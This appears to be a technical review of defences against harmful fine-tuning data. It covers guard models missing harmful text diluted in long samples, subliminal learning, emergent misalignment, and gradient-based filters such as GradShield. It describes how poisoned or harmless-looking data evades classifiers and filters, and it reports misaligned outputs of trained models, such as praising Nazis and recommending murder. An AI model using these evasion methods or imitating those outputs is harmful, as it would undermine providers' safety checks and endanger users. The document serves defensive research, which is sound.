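A guard model may detect a harmful passage presented alone but miss it in a longer text. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on fine-tuning data with Granite Guardian 3.0 8B and ShieldGemma 9B in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples*. Both models blocked substantially fewer harmful samples when the same content was embedded in longer, otherwise harmless text. An and colleagues describe this as a stress test and do not claim that the samples would evade every detector.

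An and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on data containing a small share of such samples. The attack success rate was 31.8% when these samples made up 1% of the dataset and 51.5% when they made up 5%. The data was unfiltered, so these results do not show how much damage remains after a guard removes what it can detect. Their remedy is a training method that reduces how much the model learns from harmful passages.

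In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) measured the effect of length in more detail by placing harmful passages inside neutral text. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at two levels of strictness. The table shows the detection rates of five of the models, in per cent.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5 | 21.6 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
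| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1 | 37.7 | 25.9 | 14.5 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4 | 76.3 | 13.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9 | 84.6 | 80.0 | 33.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7 | 81.6 | 81.3 | 68.9 |

Most of the fall in detection comes from other text diluting the harmful passage. When Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the harmful passage, the average detection rate fell from 85% at 256 words to 68% at 32,768 words. With neutral filler, it fell from 76% to 25%. A guard classifies a text by combining information from all of it, and in the six models they examined, the weight on the harmful passage shrank by a factor of three to five as the filler grew. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports a related pattern in general-purpose models, which did best when about a quarter of the input was harmful.

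Dilution matters less for short customer-service exchanges than for long documents or conversations with many turns. At 1,024 words, the detection rates of the stronger guards in the table had fallen by only a few percentage points, but ShieldGemma's had already halved.

### Splitting samples before review

One remedy is to split each sample into pieces and check them separately, so that a harmful passage makes up more of the text being checked. Chen and colleagues found that splitting, with settings adjusted to the length of the text, improved the average performance of six guards by 22% across five benchmarks. In another of their experiments, the guards' detection rate rose from 48% to 70% when they received only the harmful passage, which suggests that even a perfect split would leave them missing about three in ten harmful passages.

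Splitting also gives a guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless pieces and its mistakes are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless ten-piece samples. To reduce false alarms, the provider can raise the threshold or require more than one suspicious piece. Ronchetti averages the two highest scores, which reduces the effect of a single odd piece but may also hide a single harmful one.

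Where a sample is cut also affects how accurately the guard judges it. A history lesson might quote a racist speech and then explain why it was wrong, but a guard that receives only the quotation can't take the explanation into account. Conversely, a request and its answer may each look harmless when separated. Dividing a sample between complete exchanges should cause fewer such errors than cutting every 300 words, and overlapping pieces would help where an exchange is too long. The provider can also keep checking the whole sample, and flag it if either the whole or any piece looks harmful, but this requires more computing and causes more false alarms.

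### When meaning does not settle purpose

Even when a sample's meaning is clear, its purpose may not be. A company that teaches employees to recognize fraud may want a model that writes realistic scam emails for its exercises. A fraudster would want the same model and could upload identical samples. A reviewer that sees only the text could not tell these customers apart, however well it understood the emails.

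A written policy can narrow the problem. It might allow emails that include notes on their warning signs and reject those that impersonate a real bank, though this would also reject some legitimate exercises. Alternatively, the provider could ask what the model is for and send doubtful cases to a person. A careless customer would probably answer truthfully, but a malicious one can lie, so the answer is more useful for spotting training data that doesn't match the stated purpose than as proof of good intent.

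Medical text raises the same question. A nurse needs to know what dose of a common painkiller damages the liver, but that information is dangerous for someone planning self-harm. A reviewer would expect to find it in a hospital's dataset but not in a travel agency's. The reviewer also needs to know enough medicine to tell a correct warning from dangerous advice, and *SafePro* concludes that existing guard models lack this kind of specialist knowledge.

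Guards can lose their safety training too, so fine-tuning one on medical text is a risky solution. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning on entirely harmless specialist data reduced Granite Guardian's refusal rate from 85% to zero and made all its outputs ambiguous. A provider that adapts a guard should therefore repeat the full test afterwards, including the samples unrelated to medicine.

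A customer training a fiction-writing assistant may need hundreds of threats spoken by villains. A reviewer could ask what a reader could do with the text outside the story. A threat against an invented character is of little use to anyone, but a reader could follow accurate instructions for making a poison even if a character recites them. Translation and summarization are also hard to judge, because the task may be harmless when the text is not. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) treats this combination as a risk of its own. For example, a court interpreter's training data might contain real threats with faithful translations, and the provider would have to decide whether to accept them.

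In languages with little training data, a guard may miss the purpose of a training sample even when it is obvious to any fluent reader. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the user's request into French, the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters changed 1.5% more of their verdicts than when only the spaces changed. In Amharic, they changed 4.4% more. Nemotron Nano 9B detected 54% of unsafe actions in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer in Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash did equally well in every language. Only the request was translated, so a training sample written entirely in Amharic might cause more errors.

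*OpenGuardrails* lists support for 119 languages, but a provider has to measure how well a guard works in each language it accepts. That requires people who can read the samples. Demirkiran and Ernstberger had nobody who read Swahili or Amharic, so they checked the test using two language models and translations back into English.

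## When no single sample contains the harm

Even a perfect reviewer can find only the harm that a text contains. Suppose a letting agency uploads 1,000 replies to people who want to rent a flat. If one reply threatens an applicant, the harm is in that sample, and a reviewer who reads it will notice. If the replies are all polite but turn down most applicants with foreign names, each for a plausible reason, the harm is in a pattern across samples. No single reply reveals the pattern, but sorting the replies by name would. If the replies are fair in every respect but a model trained on them starts to help with robberies, the harm exists only in the effect on the model, and nobody could find it even by reading all 1,000 replies.

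The everyday examples in Alpaca did harm only through their effect on the model. Neither a single-sample check nor a dataset-level check can be expected to flag such data unless the text happens to contain some sign of that effect.

### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from another model's output although the output has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Their main experiment went as follows:

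1. They instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to love owls. This model was the teacher.
2. The teacher received short lists of numbers and continued them.
3. A filter discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal.

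Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that the student named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, compared it to a basket-weaving class whose students pick up the professor's gambling addiction, though the professor never mentioned gambling.

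Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher that, unlike the one that favoured owls, gave harmful advice and expressed hostile aims. Its student did the same, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations from the training data. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* reports one exchange in which a user complained about a husband and the student recommended killing him.

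Cloud and colleagues searched the number lists for the trait by asking other language models to judge them and by putting lists into a model's prompt instead of training on them. Neither method revealed the trait, as Hadley and Gultepe recount in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the effect. The trait also transferred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. If the lists contained a message about owls that any reader could in principle decode, a different model should have been able to learn from it too.

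### Why the teacher and student must start out alike

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Suppose training has changed the teacher's weights from θ₀ to θ₀ + d, where d is small, and the student still has the weights θ₀. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd, where the matrix J records how fast each output changes with each weight. The student trains to close the gap by minimizing half its squared size. One gradient step with learning rate η then changes the student's weights by

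s = η Jᵀ J d

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

s · d = η ‖Jd‖²

which can't be negative. It is positive whenever the trait makes any difference to the outputs on those inputs, however irrelevant the inputs are to the trait.

Suppose a toy model has two weights and a single output, w₁ + 2w₂. If training raised the teacher's w₁ by 3 and w₂ by 1, its output rose by 5. To match it, the student raises w₁ by 5η and w₂ by 10η, so both weights increase, as the teacher's did, but in different proportions. A model with a different starting point could match the same output by changing weights unrelated to the trait.

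The theorem covers only a single step near the shared starting point. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem gives no guarantee for a whole training run, or for a teacher that has moved far from that point.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over a whole training run, using a small classifier of handwritten digits with ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to classify digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never saw a digit in training, yet it classified an average of 55% of the test digits correctly across 100 runs, where guessing would get 10%.

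At 78% of the steps, the student's gradient pointed slightly toward better digit classification. The average alignment was only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student copied the three outputs as well as before.

The theorem doesn't quite fit the owl experiment, because a teacher that has only received an instruction has the same weights as its student. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose a mechanism for this case. They found that the instruction adds a roughly constant vector, called a steering vector, to the teacher's internal state. This slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. Learning to add a similar vector helps the student predict those numbers, and that vector also changes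 the student's answers about animals.

In tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B, removing the vector while the teacher wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all the effect. Undoing the matching change in the trained student removed more than half the trait. The account also explains why preferences for some animals transfer and others don't. Adding the vector directly failed to produce four of 16 animal preferences in Qwen, and those four also did not transfer through numbers.

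Hadley and Gultepe, working with Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, found a steering vector only in students whose teachers had received one directly. Students of instructed teachers acquired the preference without it, so the mechanism remains unsettled. Their results also suggest that most of the signal comes from accidental connections inside the model, rather than from associations a clever reviewer could notice, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because people say that cats have nine lives. If such associations carried the trait, adding random noise to both models' weights should have weakened the transfer. Instead, the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama.

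### How well the effect replicates

Several groups have reproduced subliminal learning in open models, but it is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaks at a moderate LoRA rank, which sets how many weights are added, and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also depends on the standing instructions. Qwen named the wolf as its favourite in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a wolf-loving model, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the same standing instructions as in training and 12.9% with none.

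Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe report that some of their Llama students named the target animal in almost every answer. The results may differ because Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 number lists instead of 10,000 and tuned the training settings for each model.

The transferred trait may also be cruder than a preference. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students of a model that processes both text and images. Of 56 students trained only on numbers, 53 shifted their internal representations of unrelated pictures toward the teacher's favourite subject. But students of a teacher that hated cats named the cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-lover (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had picked up the teacher's focus on cats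 but mostly not its hatred of them. Students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson, however, rarely named them as favourites.

For a fine-tuning service, this makes accidental transfer of a complex harmful trait look less likely than the headline result suggests. Transfer is still possible, because many services use LoRA and customers often have a model write their training data. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA would be a poor remedy, because it damaged refusals much more in Cao and colleagues' tests.

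### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can also spread far beyond the subject of the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, though none of this appeared in its training data (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

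How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it did so 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had picked after seeing the results, but 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how often the model would misbehave in general.

Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, one with a dataset of secure code and one with insecure code that the user explained was for an educational purpose, such as a class on security. Neither produced broad misalignment, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), so flawed code alone was not enough to cause the bad behaviour in these tests. A plausible reading is that the model learns what sort of assistant would write such an answer, and an assistant that gives a teacher flawed code is being helpful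 rather than sabotaging a customer's program.

The educational control had hidden some misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and stated in the test questions that the task was educational, the model gave misaligned answers. Mixing in harmless conversations hid the problem in a similar way. With insecure code making up as much as 90% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary test questions. When the test asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembled the training data, the rate was 25.0% for the 90% mixture and 22.3% for a mixture with 20% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 43.3% and 31.2%.

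Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the original finding in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models, comparing a version of each trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code. They had the models complete sentences such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship when trained on secure code and about threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both very large, became misaligned in both of their training runs, while three others did so in one run out of two. Emergent misalignment is real, but most of the models tested didn't show it consistently.

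### The argument against single-sample checks

These experiments lend support to a general argument:

1. A single-sample check judges each sample alone.
2. Each sample in a harmful dataset could have come from an honest customer.
3. The harm lies in the combination of samples, not in any one of them.
4. Therefore no threshold on the check's score separates harmful datasets from honest ones.

*Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) raised this kind of objection to existing defences. It showed that harmless-looking data could pass the checks on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and still teach a model harmful behaviour.

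The conclusion has a precise form. Suppose a check flags a sample when its score exceeds a threshold, and let δ be the largest difference between the probabilities that harmful and honest uploads give to any set of samples. Then, for every threshold,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ δ

If each sample is equally common in both sources, δ is zero, and a threshold low enough to catch 40% of the harmful samples also flags 40% of the honest ones. A better reviewer can't change this, because the limit holds for any score that depends only on the sample.

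For δ to be near zero, honest customers would have to send such samples about as often as malicious ones do, not just be capable of sending them. This is doubtful in both experiments. A security engineer could find the flaw in each piece of insecure code. Honest companies do have flawed code in their archives, but few would upload thousands of flawed answers and nothing else. Lists of arbitrary numbers are also odd training data for a chatbot, and a provider could ask the customer what they are for. The premise is much more plausible for ordinary customer-service replies or everyday advice.

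The definition of a false positive also matters. If the same samples would weaken the model's safety training no matter who uploaded them, flagging them is correct even when the customer meant well. The argument is strongest against a provider trying to infer customers' intentions. A provider that cares only about the trained model has more options, though it may have to reject a lot of useful data.

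The harm lies partly in the combination of samples, but some tokens matter more than others. In Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment, each step contributed very little, and the student learned to classify digits only because the small contributions added up. Amjith and colleagues cite work that traced most of the transfer in number lists to the few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different numbers. When training ignored those positions, the transfer mostly stopped. To find them, a provider needs a guess about what the trait might be, and it usually doesn't have one.

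Removing the most suspicious samples can also fail because the remaining ones are enough to teach the behaviour. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The trained model's answers often expressed doubt that the year was 2026, as its teacher's did. Dropping the 734 prompts whose answers mentioned a date had almost no effect, but replacing those answers with ones from a different model family's training data removed the habit. The two Gemini models had different starting weights, so this was not subliminal learning in the strict sense. The researchers suspect that milder traces of the behaviour, or a consistent personality across all the answers, kept the habit in place after filtering.

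In subliminal learning, the harm depends on the base model as well as the combination of samples. The same number lists that give one model a preference for owls have little effect on another. In a preliminary experiment with no teacher model, Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, shifted models' favourite animals just by choosing which random numbers to train them on. The numbers that worked best varied between models and even between training runs, so a provider couldn't keep a list of suspicious ones.

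### Looking across the dataset

The premise that a check judges each sample alone is the easiest to drop, because the provider has the whole dataset. Suppose honest letting agencies reject 50% of applicants with foreign names, and an upload contains 1,000 replies to such applicants, of which 600 are rejections. One rejection says almost nothing about the agency. For the whole set, the provider can compute

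z = (k − np) / √(np(1 − p))

where k is the number of rejections, n the number of replies and p the honest rate. Here z is 100 / 15.8, or 6.3, and chance alone would almost never produce a value that high.

However, the provider has to think of counting rejections by name and know the rate in honest data. A program that checked 10,000 features of every dataset, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm, would raise about ten false alarms per clean dataset. An unusual pattern may also be the purpose of the customer's fine-tuning job. A law firm's data will contain far more legal terms than a general collection, and a company that sells one brand of phone will recommend it every time.

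*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of dataset-level checks. One check flagged samples containing words that were unusually common in the upload compared with a reference dataset. In another, GPT-5.1-mini searched 1,000 samples for suspicious themes, then removed every sample that matched one. Other checks turned samples into embeddings and looked for clusters or outliers.

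Draganov and colleagues first tested the word counts and the model reviewer on planted data from earlier research. In some tests, the checks used prior information about what had been planted. The table shows detection rates as percentages.

| Planted data | Advance knowledge? | Word counts | Model reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples with a nonsense trigger word | No | 100 | 100 |
| Facts about Hitler that lead a model to adopt his persona | Yes | 100 | 100 |
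| Answers about Israeli dishes | Yes | 0 | 100 |
| Two reconstructed datasets from Davies and colleagues' study | Yes | Not tested | 100 |

The harm in the Hitler facts lies in the pattern, since a customer could have an innocent reason to include any one of them. When given a description of what to look for, the model reviewer removed every planted sample in the last three rows and almost no harmless ones. Davies and colleagues' argument therefore doesn't show that such data are undetectable, although a provider would rarely have such a full description. Without one, word counts flagged 3.6% of the samples in a clean dataset, and the model reviewer flagged 7.8%. These checks are therefore better suited to removing samples or choosing which uploads a person should examine than to rejecting whole jobs.

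Filtering can still fail without the premise. The hidden influence in Draganov and colleagues' dataset survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, including one that paraphrased every answer.

That study mainly steered opinions, for example toward a religion or a politician, and did not try to remove safety training. Data that teach a model to comply with harmful requests may leave clearer traces, because the model has to change how it responds to a whole class of requests. But comparing Alpaca with ordinary data would reveal nothing unusual, because Alpaca is itself a standard example of ordinary data. To detect that kind of harm, the provider has to use the model, either by estimating the samples' effect on it from gradients or by questioning it after training. Questioning sometimes revealed the influence that Draganov and colleagues' filters had missed.

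## Scoring samples by what they do to the model

To catch samples like those in Alpaca, which look harmless but weaken refusals, a provider has to score each sample by how much training on it would reduce the model's safety, rather than by whether the text is harmful. The score depends on the model's weights as well as the text, so the same sample can score high for one model and low for another. The provider can compute the score because it holds the weights.

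Three studies from 2024 took this approach. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, ranked the samples in Alpaca and Dolly by how closely their gradients matched those of ten harmful examples, minus how closely they matched those of refusals of the same ten requests. They then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 highest-ranked Alpaca samples. The model gave fully harmful answers to 66.5% of test requests, compared with 13% after training on 100 random samples and 3.8% after training on the 100 lowest-ranked. A simpler ranking, which compared internal states instead of gradients, reached 71%. When the gradient ranking left out the refusals, the lowest-ranked samples did about as much damage as the highest-ranked.

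The other two studies built filters. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) assumes that harmful samples are outliers. Its filter, SAFT, finds the directions in which the model's internal representations of the samples vary most and removes the samples that lie furthest out. On data that was 25% harmful, SAFT cut the share of harmful answers from 39.9% to 28.8%, whereas removing the same number of samples at random cut it only to 37.9%. SAFT needs 100 labelled samples to set its threshold. *SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) learns a weight for every sample, chosen so that a model trained on the weighted data also fits a set of safe examples. On harmful requests, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 3 model's answers to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model 69% of the time, compared with 56% for a model trained on a random 80% of the data. On harmless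 data, SEAL was only slightly better than random selection. Learning the weights took 14 to 20 hours in a test where fine-tuning took 16.

### How GradShield scores a sample

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, define the harm a sample does by leaving it out:

harm(x) = E[safety of the model trained without x] − E[safety of the model trained with x]

Here E is the average over everything random in training, such as the order of the samples. A positive value means the sample makes the model less safe. Measuring this value directly is impractical because, for a dataset of 1,100 samples, the provider would have to fine-tune the model 1,101 times and repeat each run to average out the randomness.

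Gradients give an estimate without any retraining. Let L(x) be the training loss on sample x and S a safety score that is higher for safer models. One training step on x moves the weights by −η∇L(x), where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the safety score changes by about the dot product of that movement and its own gradient, ∇S. The safety lost is therefore about

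η ∇L(x) · ∇S

Since η is the same for every sample, GradShield uses the dot product alone as the score.

In an example model with only two weights and a safety gradient of (1, 0.5), raising either weight makes the model safer. Sample A has the training gradient (2, −1), so its score is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0.5 = 1.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, training on A changes the weights by (−0.2, 0.1). The change in the first weight lowers safety by 0.2 and the change in the second raises it by 0.05, for a net loss of 0.15. The table shows two other samples.

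| Sample | Training gradient | Score | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.5 | −0.15 |
| B | (1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −0.5 | +0.05 |

Sample B changes the weights as much as A does, but in a direction that doesn't affect safety. A filter that removed samples with large gradients would treat the two alike.

Hu and colleagues prove that this estimate, averaged over the weights a model passes through during training, differs from the leave-one-out value by order nη², where n is the number of training steps. In their main experiments n was about 410 and η was 0.0001, so nη² was about 4% of η. But the bound omits a constant factor that could be large. The proof also assumes, in effect, that two runs differing by one sample never drift further apart than a single step would put them.

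The practical version takes two shortcuts. It computes both gradients at the original weights instead of following the model through training, and it uses one harmful test request instead of a whole benchmark. Using one request seems safe, because across 500 samples, scores based on one request correlated at 0.92 with the average of scores based on nine others.

Evidence on the first is mixed. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a similar estimate from untrained weights predicted which test prompts would be most affected by training on insecure code, with a correlation of about 0.79. The correlation was as strong after 375 steps as after 20. However, an estimate for one training task predicted the effects of another nearly as well. The estimates mostly captured how easily the response to each prompt shifts under any training, rather than effects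 specific to insecure code.

### Why two words can stand in for safety

The attack success rate cannot serve as S, because it comes from counting complete answers and has no gradient. Hu and colleagues use a substitute:

S = ℓ(I) − ℓ(Sure)

where ℓ is the score that the model gives a token before it converts scores into probabilities. Both scores are for the first token of the answer to a harmful request. "I" usually begins a refusal such as "I cannot help with that", and "Sure" begins an answer that complies. If S is 5, the model is about 148 times as likely to start with "I" as with "Sure".

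Before fine-tuning, "I" was Llama-3.1-8B's most likely first token for every harmful request Hu and colleagues tested. "Sure" replaced it within 10 to 15 steps of training on a dataset that included harmful samples. S also began to fall at about the same time as the attack success rate began to rise.

The two words belong to the model's answer to a test request, and the customer's samples need not contain either, so the method is not another word filter. When Hu and colleagues changed how the answers in the harmful samples began, GradShield still held the attack success rate to 7%. The words may need to change for a model that refuses in another language or usually opens its refusals differently.

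### From scores to a retrained model

GradShield computes the scores only when it has a reason to suspect the data:

1. Fine-tune the original model on the whole dataset.
2. Test the new model on harmful requests. If it passes, release it and stop.
3. If it fails, score every sample with the original model.
4. Choose a threshold from the distribution of the scores.
5. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the samples below the threshold.
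6. Test safety and utility, and release the model if both are good enough. Otherwise, lower the threshold if the model is unsafe, or raise it if the model does the customer's task badly, and go back to step 5.
7. Reject the job if no model passes within a set number of rounds.

To choose the threshold, the program fits the scores with one bell curve and with a mixture of two. If the mixture fits much better, it treats the lower-scoring group as harmless and sets the threshold at that group's highest score. Otherwise, it sets the threshold at the mean score plus two standard deviations. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, it would remove every sample that scores above 1.2.

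Unlike SAFT's rule, this one needs no labelled samples. However, it removes some samples even when the whole dataset is harmless, about 23 in 1,000 if the scores follow a bell curve exactly. Customers with clean data rarely lose samples this way, because their models usually pass the first test.

### How well GradShield worked

In the main experiments, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 samples of a legitimate task (summarizing chat conversations) mixed with 100 harmful samples. They used two sets of explicit harmful data, one much more damaging than the other, and a set of implicit harmful data based on examples that Qi and colleagues used in 2023. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, with the mean and standard deviation over five random seeds for the implicit data.

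| Defence | Explicit, severe | Explicit, mild | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98 | 16 | 75 ± 12 |
| OpenAI moderation | 75 | 21 | 29 ± 14 |
| Llama Guard | 7 | 11 | 53 ± 25 |
| SEAL | 98 | 15 | Not reported |
| SafeInstr | 93 | 0 | 8 ± 4 |
| GradShield | 1 | 6 | 1 ± 1 |

On the severe explicit data, Llama Guard did nearly as well as GradShield, as expected, since it only had to recognize openly harmful text. GradShield's advantage was much larger on the implicit data, where Llama Guard's results also varied widely between seeds. Hu and colleagues don't report the variation between seeds for the explicit data.

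The paper claims that GradShield outperformed every alternative and always kept attack success below 6%. The results on the mild explicit data contradict both claims. Attack success there was 6% with GradShield, 2% with another method, and zero with SafeInstr, which adds 100 examples of safe behaviour to the customer's data.

Hu and colleagues also used a crude method to count attacks. They put 100 harmful requests to each model and counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of phrases such as "I cannot", so the numbers in the table come from a word filter. A second measure supports the larger differences. GPT-4.1 rated the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and GradShield lowered the average from 4.96 to 1.04 on the severe data and from 3.75 to 1.01 on the implicit data. On the mild data the average started at only 1.31, so there was little harm to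 prevent, and it fell to 1.20.

Filtering barely reduced the model's usefulness to the customer. Summary quality was the same with GradShield as with no defence. In tests with news classification, school mathematics and two sets of science questions, accuracy changed by between −3 and +4 percentage points, and attack success stayed at or below 5%. Each utility score came from only 100 test cases, so differences of this size could be due to chance. Results on three other models, including Qwen2.5-7B, were about as good as on Llama-3.1-8B.

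Filtering was less effective when more of the dataset was harmful. With a dataset of 1,000 samples, one round reduced attack success to 2% or less when 10% or 30% of the samples were harmful. When half were harmful, attack success was 26% after the first round and 1% after the second. At 90% harmful, the first round barely reduced it, and it was 25% after the second. A provider would probably reject that job, and the customer would lose little because only 100 of the samples were harmless.

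Scoring takes about as long as one pass through the training data. Hu and colleagues describe this as a 25% overhead on a job of four passes, but that figure leaves out the retraining. A job that fails its first safety test needs four passes for the initial training, one for scoring and nearly four for retraining on the filtered data, so it takes a little over twice as long as an ordinary job. Each further round takes up to four more passes. The only extra step for a clean job is the safety test.

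### Damage that the first test misses

GradShield's main weakness is its second step. If the first fine-tuned model passes the safety test, the provider releases it without scoring any samples. Hu and colleagues assume the test measures safety accurately. They exclude backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and data that hide harmful content in a code, because both can produce a model that does well on the test.

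The same gap can appear without a deliberate backdoor. The GPT-4o models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations misbehaved mainly when a question resembled the training data. They would have passed a test of ordinary questions, and GradShield would have done nothing.

The provider could score every upload, whatever the test result, with one extra pass. This would catch some damage too slight to fail the test, but it would also remove a few samples from every clean dataset. It would probably miss backdoors. The safety gradient comes from an ordinary harmful request, and a sample that changes the model's behaviour only when a trigger is present may hardly affect the answer to that request.

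Scoring also depends on a safe starting model. Hu and colleagues repeated the scoring with models that had already learned from harmful data, and the gap between the scores of harmful and harmless samples collapsed. Models trained on the filtered data became highly harmful. A provider that lets customers continue training a fine-tuned model should therefore check that model for harmful behaviour first, or score with the original model from before fine-tuning.

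The experiments are also limited by their data, in which 100 harmful samples stood out from 1,000 harmless ones. Hu and colleagues used Alpaca only as an example of harmless data, and it generally scored lower than the harmful sets. But Alpaca consistently weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' LoRA runs. If many samples each do a little damage, a threshold may have no distinct group to separate.

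### Reading internal states instead of gradients

Computing a gradient for every sample requires a backward pass through the model. Other methods run the sample forward only and read the model's internal state. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and others introduced persona vectors, directions in the internal state that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They also used the vectors to screen training data, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Concept Influence*. The score is

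score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector, x the request, y the answer in the training sample and y′ the answer the model would give by itself. The function a gives the model's internal state for a request and answer. If the training answer lies at 3.0 along the malice vector and the model's own answer at 0.5, the score is 2.5. The subtraction matters because a sample can only teach the model something to the extent that it differs from what the model already does.

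Kowal and colleagues show how the persona-vector score relates to gradients. They start with a formula for a sample's influence on the trait, which multiplies two gradients much as GradShield does and also corrects for the curvature of the loss. If one ignores the curvature and the way a weight change learned from one text carries over to another, the formula reduces approximately to the persona-vector score. These simplifications are drastic, but they cut the time to score 1,000 samples from 1,170 seconds to 142, or to 57 if the model's own answer is also left out.

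To compare the methods, Kowal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on datasets that were half harmless data and half misaligned data, such as bad medical advice. They then removed the highest-scoring samples and trained again. The full formula prevented malicious behaviour most effectively. The two scores that need less compute often did about as well as a standard gradient method that measures influence on particular test answers.

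In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to refusals. They collected 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and recorded the model's internal states for both. Subtracting the average state for the refusals from the average state for the harmful answers gives a compliance vector. DataShield scores a sample by how much further its answer lies along that vector than the model's own answer would. To avoid generating an answer for every sample, it estimates where the model's answer would lie from the internal state at the end of the request.

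This ranking was accurate at its extremes. Llama 3 8B answered 91% of one set of harmful requests after training on the 1,000 highest-scoring samples in Dolly, 37% after training on random samples, and 2% after training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring samples. When Llama Guard ranked the same dataset, the figures were 82.5% for its highest-scoring samples and 66.8% for its lowest, so even the samples it rated safest did more damage than random ones.

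Filtering a dataset was less successful. Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 samples from Alpaca or Dolly, removed the 20% with the highest scores and trained on the rest. The table shows attack success rates in per cent on the same test requests.

| Model and data | Original model | No filter | He and colleagues | SEAL | DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.8 | 23.8 | 17.8 | 16.3 | 14.3 |
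| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.8 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 66.8 | 60.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.0 | 61.8 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.0 | 80.5 | 71.5 | 53.8 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 | 43.8 | 26.8 |
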